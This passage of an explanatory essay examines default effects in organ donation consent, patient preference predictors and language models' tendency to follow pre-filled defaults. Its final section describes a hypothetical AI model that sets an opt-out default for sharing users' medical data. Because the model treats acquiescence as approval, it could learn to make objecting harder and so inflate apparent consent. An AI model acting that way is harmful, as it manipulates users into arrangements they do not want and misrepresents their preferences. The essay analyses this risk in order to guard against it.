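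The effort needed to object is a better fit, since it can vary from ticking a box to visiting a notary. A minister might say that making objection easier would reduce donations and that making it harder would leave more unwilling people as donors. Both may be true, but the minister still has to explain why the current procedure strikes the right balance.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a "double reversal", in which poison in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence and a safe gene therapy exactly offsets the loss. Years later the poison disappears, so people will become cleverer than they originally were. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this, which suggests that raising intelligence would have been good from the start. The same reasoning could apply to transplants. Suppose safer roads threatened to cut the number of donors by a fifth, and better hospital coordination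 made up the loss. If the supply of donors later recovered, few people would dismantle the coordination to bring transplants back down to the original number, so that number was probably too low.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test does little to settle whether the state may presume consent to raise the number of donors, because the test concerns consequences and they set other moral constraints aside. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the test is useful in fewer situations than they recognise, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof.

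A student who won't swap a mug she has just been given may simply have become attached to it, which isn't irrational. Likewise, a woman who prefers to remain a donor in Austria and a non-donor in Germany may be making no mistake about her preferences. But an ethical judgement is supposed to be sound, rather than to report what someone likes. If she thought donation was morally required in one country and not in the other, solely because of the default, she would need a reason.

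### Predicting what a silent patient wanted

Some of these problems already arise in medicine. A patient preference predictor is a computer model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* illustrates the basic version with the case of a comatose young woman. If most women of her age and background would refuse continued tube feeding in her condition, the model predicts that she would too, which is reliable only to the extent that she resembles them.

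*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first proof of concept for using machine learning to predict patients' preferences. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

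The best model may have been only about five percentage points more accurate than a rule that always predicted "yes". *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* used the Swiss part of the same European survey and found that 65.2% of 1,469 older adults wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, the rule would have been right about 65% of the time.

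In the same research, only 9.3% of respondents knew how unlikely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside a hospital. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely not to want it. A model trained on the respondents' answers learns to predict what mostly misinformed people say. It could predict those answers perfectly and still recommend treatment that many patients would have refused if they had known the odds.

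Developers therefore have to decide what the model should predict, which engineers call choosing the label. *Up close and personal* (Biller-Andorno, 2021) describes a team planning a resuscitation predictor that found five possible labels: the instruction in the patient's file, the instruction the patient would have wanted, the instruction doctor and patient would have agreed on, whether staff would actually attempt resuscitation, and what would be best for the patient given the likely outcomes.

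Organ donation has similar options, and the default affects them very differently.

| Label | What a model would mostly learn |
|---|---|
| Legal consent status | The default |
| The family's decision | What relatives think, and how staff approach them |
| Whether surgeons recovered organs | Medical suitability and hospital practice, as well as consent |
| A deliberate yes or no | The wishes of people who bother to answer |
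| An answer given after clear information | Something closer to a considered preference |

In England, a program that answered "yes" for every resident would match legal consent status about 96% of the time without using any information about individuals. Freda, Maestosi and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting consent in organ donation*, have begun to assess machine-learning techniques for predicting consent, and the choice of label will matter for any system that follows. Informed answers make the best label, but no donor register collects them, so researchers would need a separate survey. A hospital could reasonably predict families' decisions to plan its staffing, but those predictions would be poor evidence of what the patient wanted and no evidence of whether donation is right.

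### Language models follow defaults too

An AI that judges whether people have followed a default may tend to follow defaults itself. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven language models in two games. In one, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. In the other, each contributes tokens to a common fund that pays out only if the total reaches 60. In some versions, the researchers added a line with a number already filled in.

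A default's "net pull" is the probability that a model gives the pre-filled number minus the probability that it gives the same number when nothing is filled in. A value of 0 means the default made no difference. The table shows the average measured net pull for four ways of presenting the number.

| How the prompt presented the number | Taking tokens | Contributing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, but can be changed | 0.53 | 0.41 |
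| Pre-filled, keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Shown by default, select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system | 0.70 | 0.32 |

All four versions leave the model free to choose. But the wording mattered when the pre-filled number was 26, which is not the recommended choice under any strategy for the game. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had a 27% chance of giving that number under the first wording, a 90% chance under the second and almost no chance under the third. Montero-Porras and colleagues also cite June 2026 work by Cherep and colleagues, in which AI agents sometimes responded to nudges much more strongly than people do.

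Wording also affects choices when there is no default. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a life-or-death vote in two versions with the same consequences. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the wording stressed that choosing A guarantees survival, and in 68.8% when it stressed that everyone survives if most people choose B.

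Neither study tested models on organ donation or moral questions. Montero-Porras and colleagues also had the models answer without written reasoning, and left out Claude and Gemini because the method needs access to a model's probabilities. Models that reason first may do better. But the results are still a reason for caution about using a language model to simulate what citizens would conclude after reflection. If the prompt describes a country where everyone is a donor unless they object, the simulated citizens might approve for much the same reason that Qwen picked 26. Developers can check for this by running the simulation under both defaults and with several wordings, and can treat any verdict that reverses as unsettled.

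### When the AI sets the default

The problem becomes circular when one system both chooses the default and learns from people's responses to it. Suppose an assistant starts sharing its users' medical data with researchers unless they object, and the users divide as participants did in the 2003 donation experiment. Of every 100 users, 42 would agree and 18 would refuse regardless of the default, while 40 would keep whichever default they were given.

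The assistant enrols all 100 people, 82 stay enrolled, and its training data show 82% approval. If it had started with nobody enrolled, the data would have shown 42%. Training then reinforces whichever setting came first, because in each case most people appear to accept it. The assistant could also learn that approval rises when objecting is harder. If it replaced the opt-out button with a phone call and half of the 18 objectors gave up, approval would reach 91%, although nobody liked the arrangement any more than before.

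Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining manipulation as pushing people into situations where their choices serve their own preferences badly. Detecting it requires an independent estimate of those preferences, which an AI that infers approval from acquiescence doesn't have. It would conclude that everyone who stayed enrolled got what they wanted, so it would find no manipulation no matter how hard it made objecting.

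Developers could partly fix this by counting only active answers as approval and recording silence separately. They could also give a small, randomly chosen group the opposite default. In this example, they would compare 82% with 42% and see that 40 people in every 100 were following the default. Random assignment is easy for an app's privacy options but much harder to defend for organ donation, where participants might die during the experiment. For organ donation, a better check is for someone other than the system's operator to tell a sample of people what the default is and who chose it, then ask them what they want.
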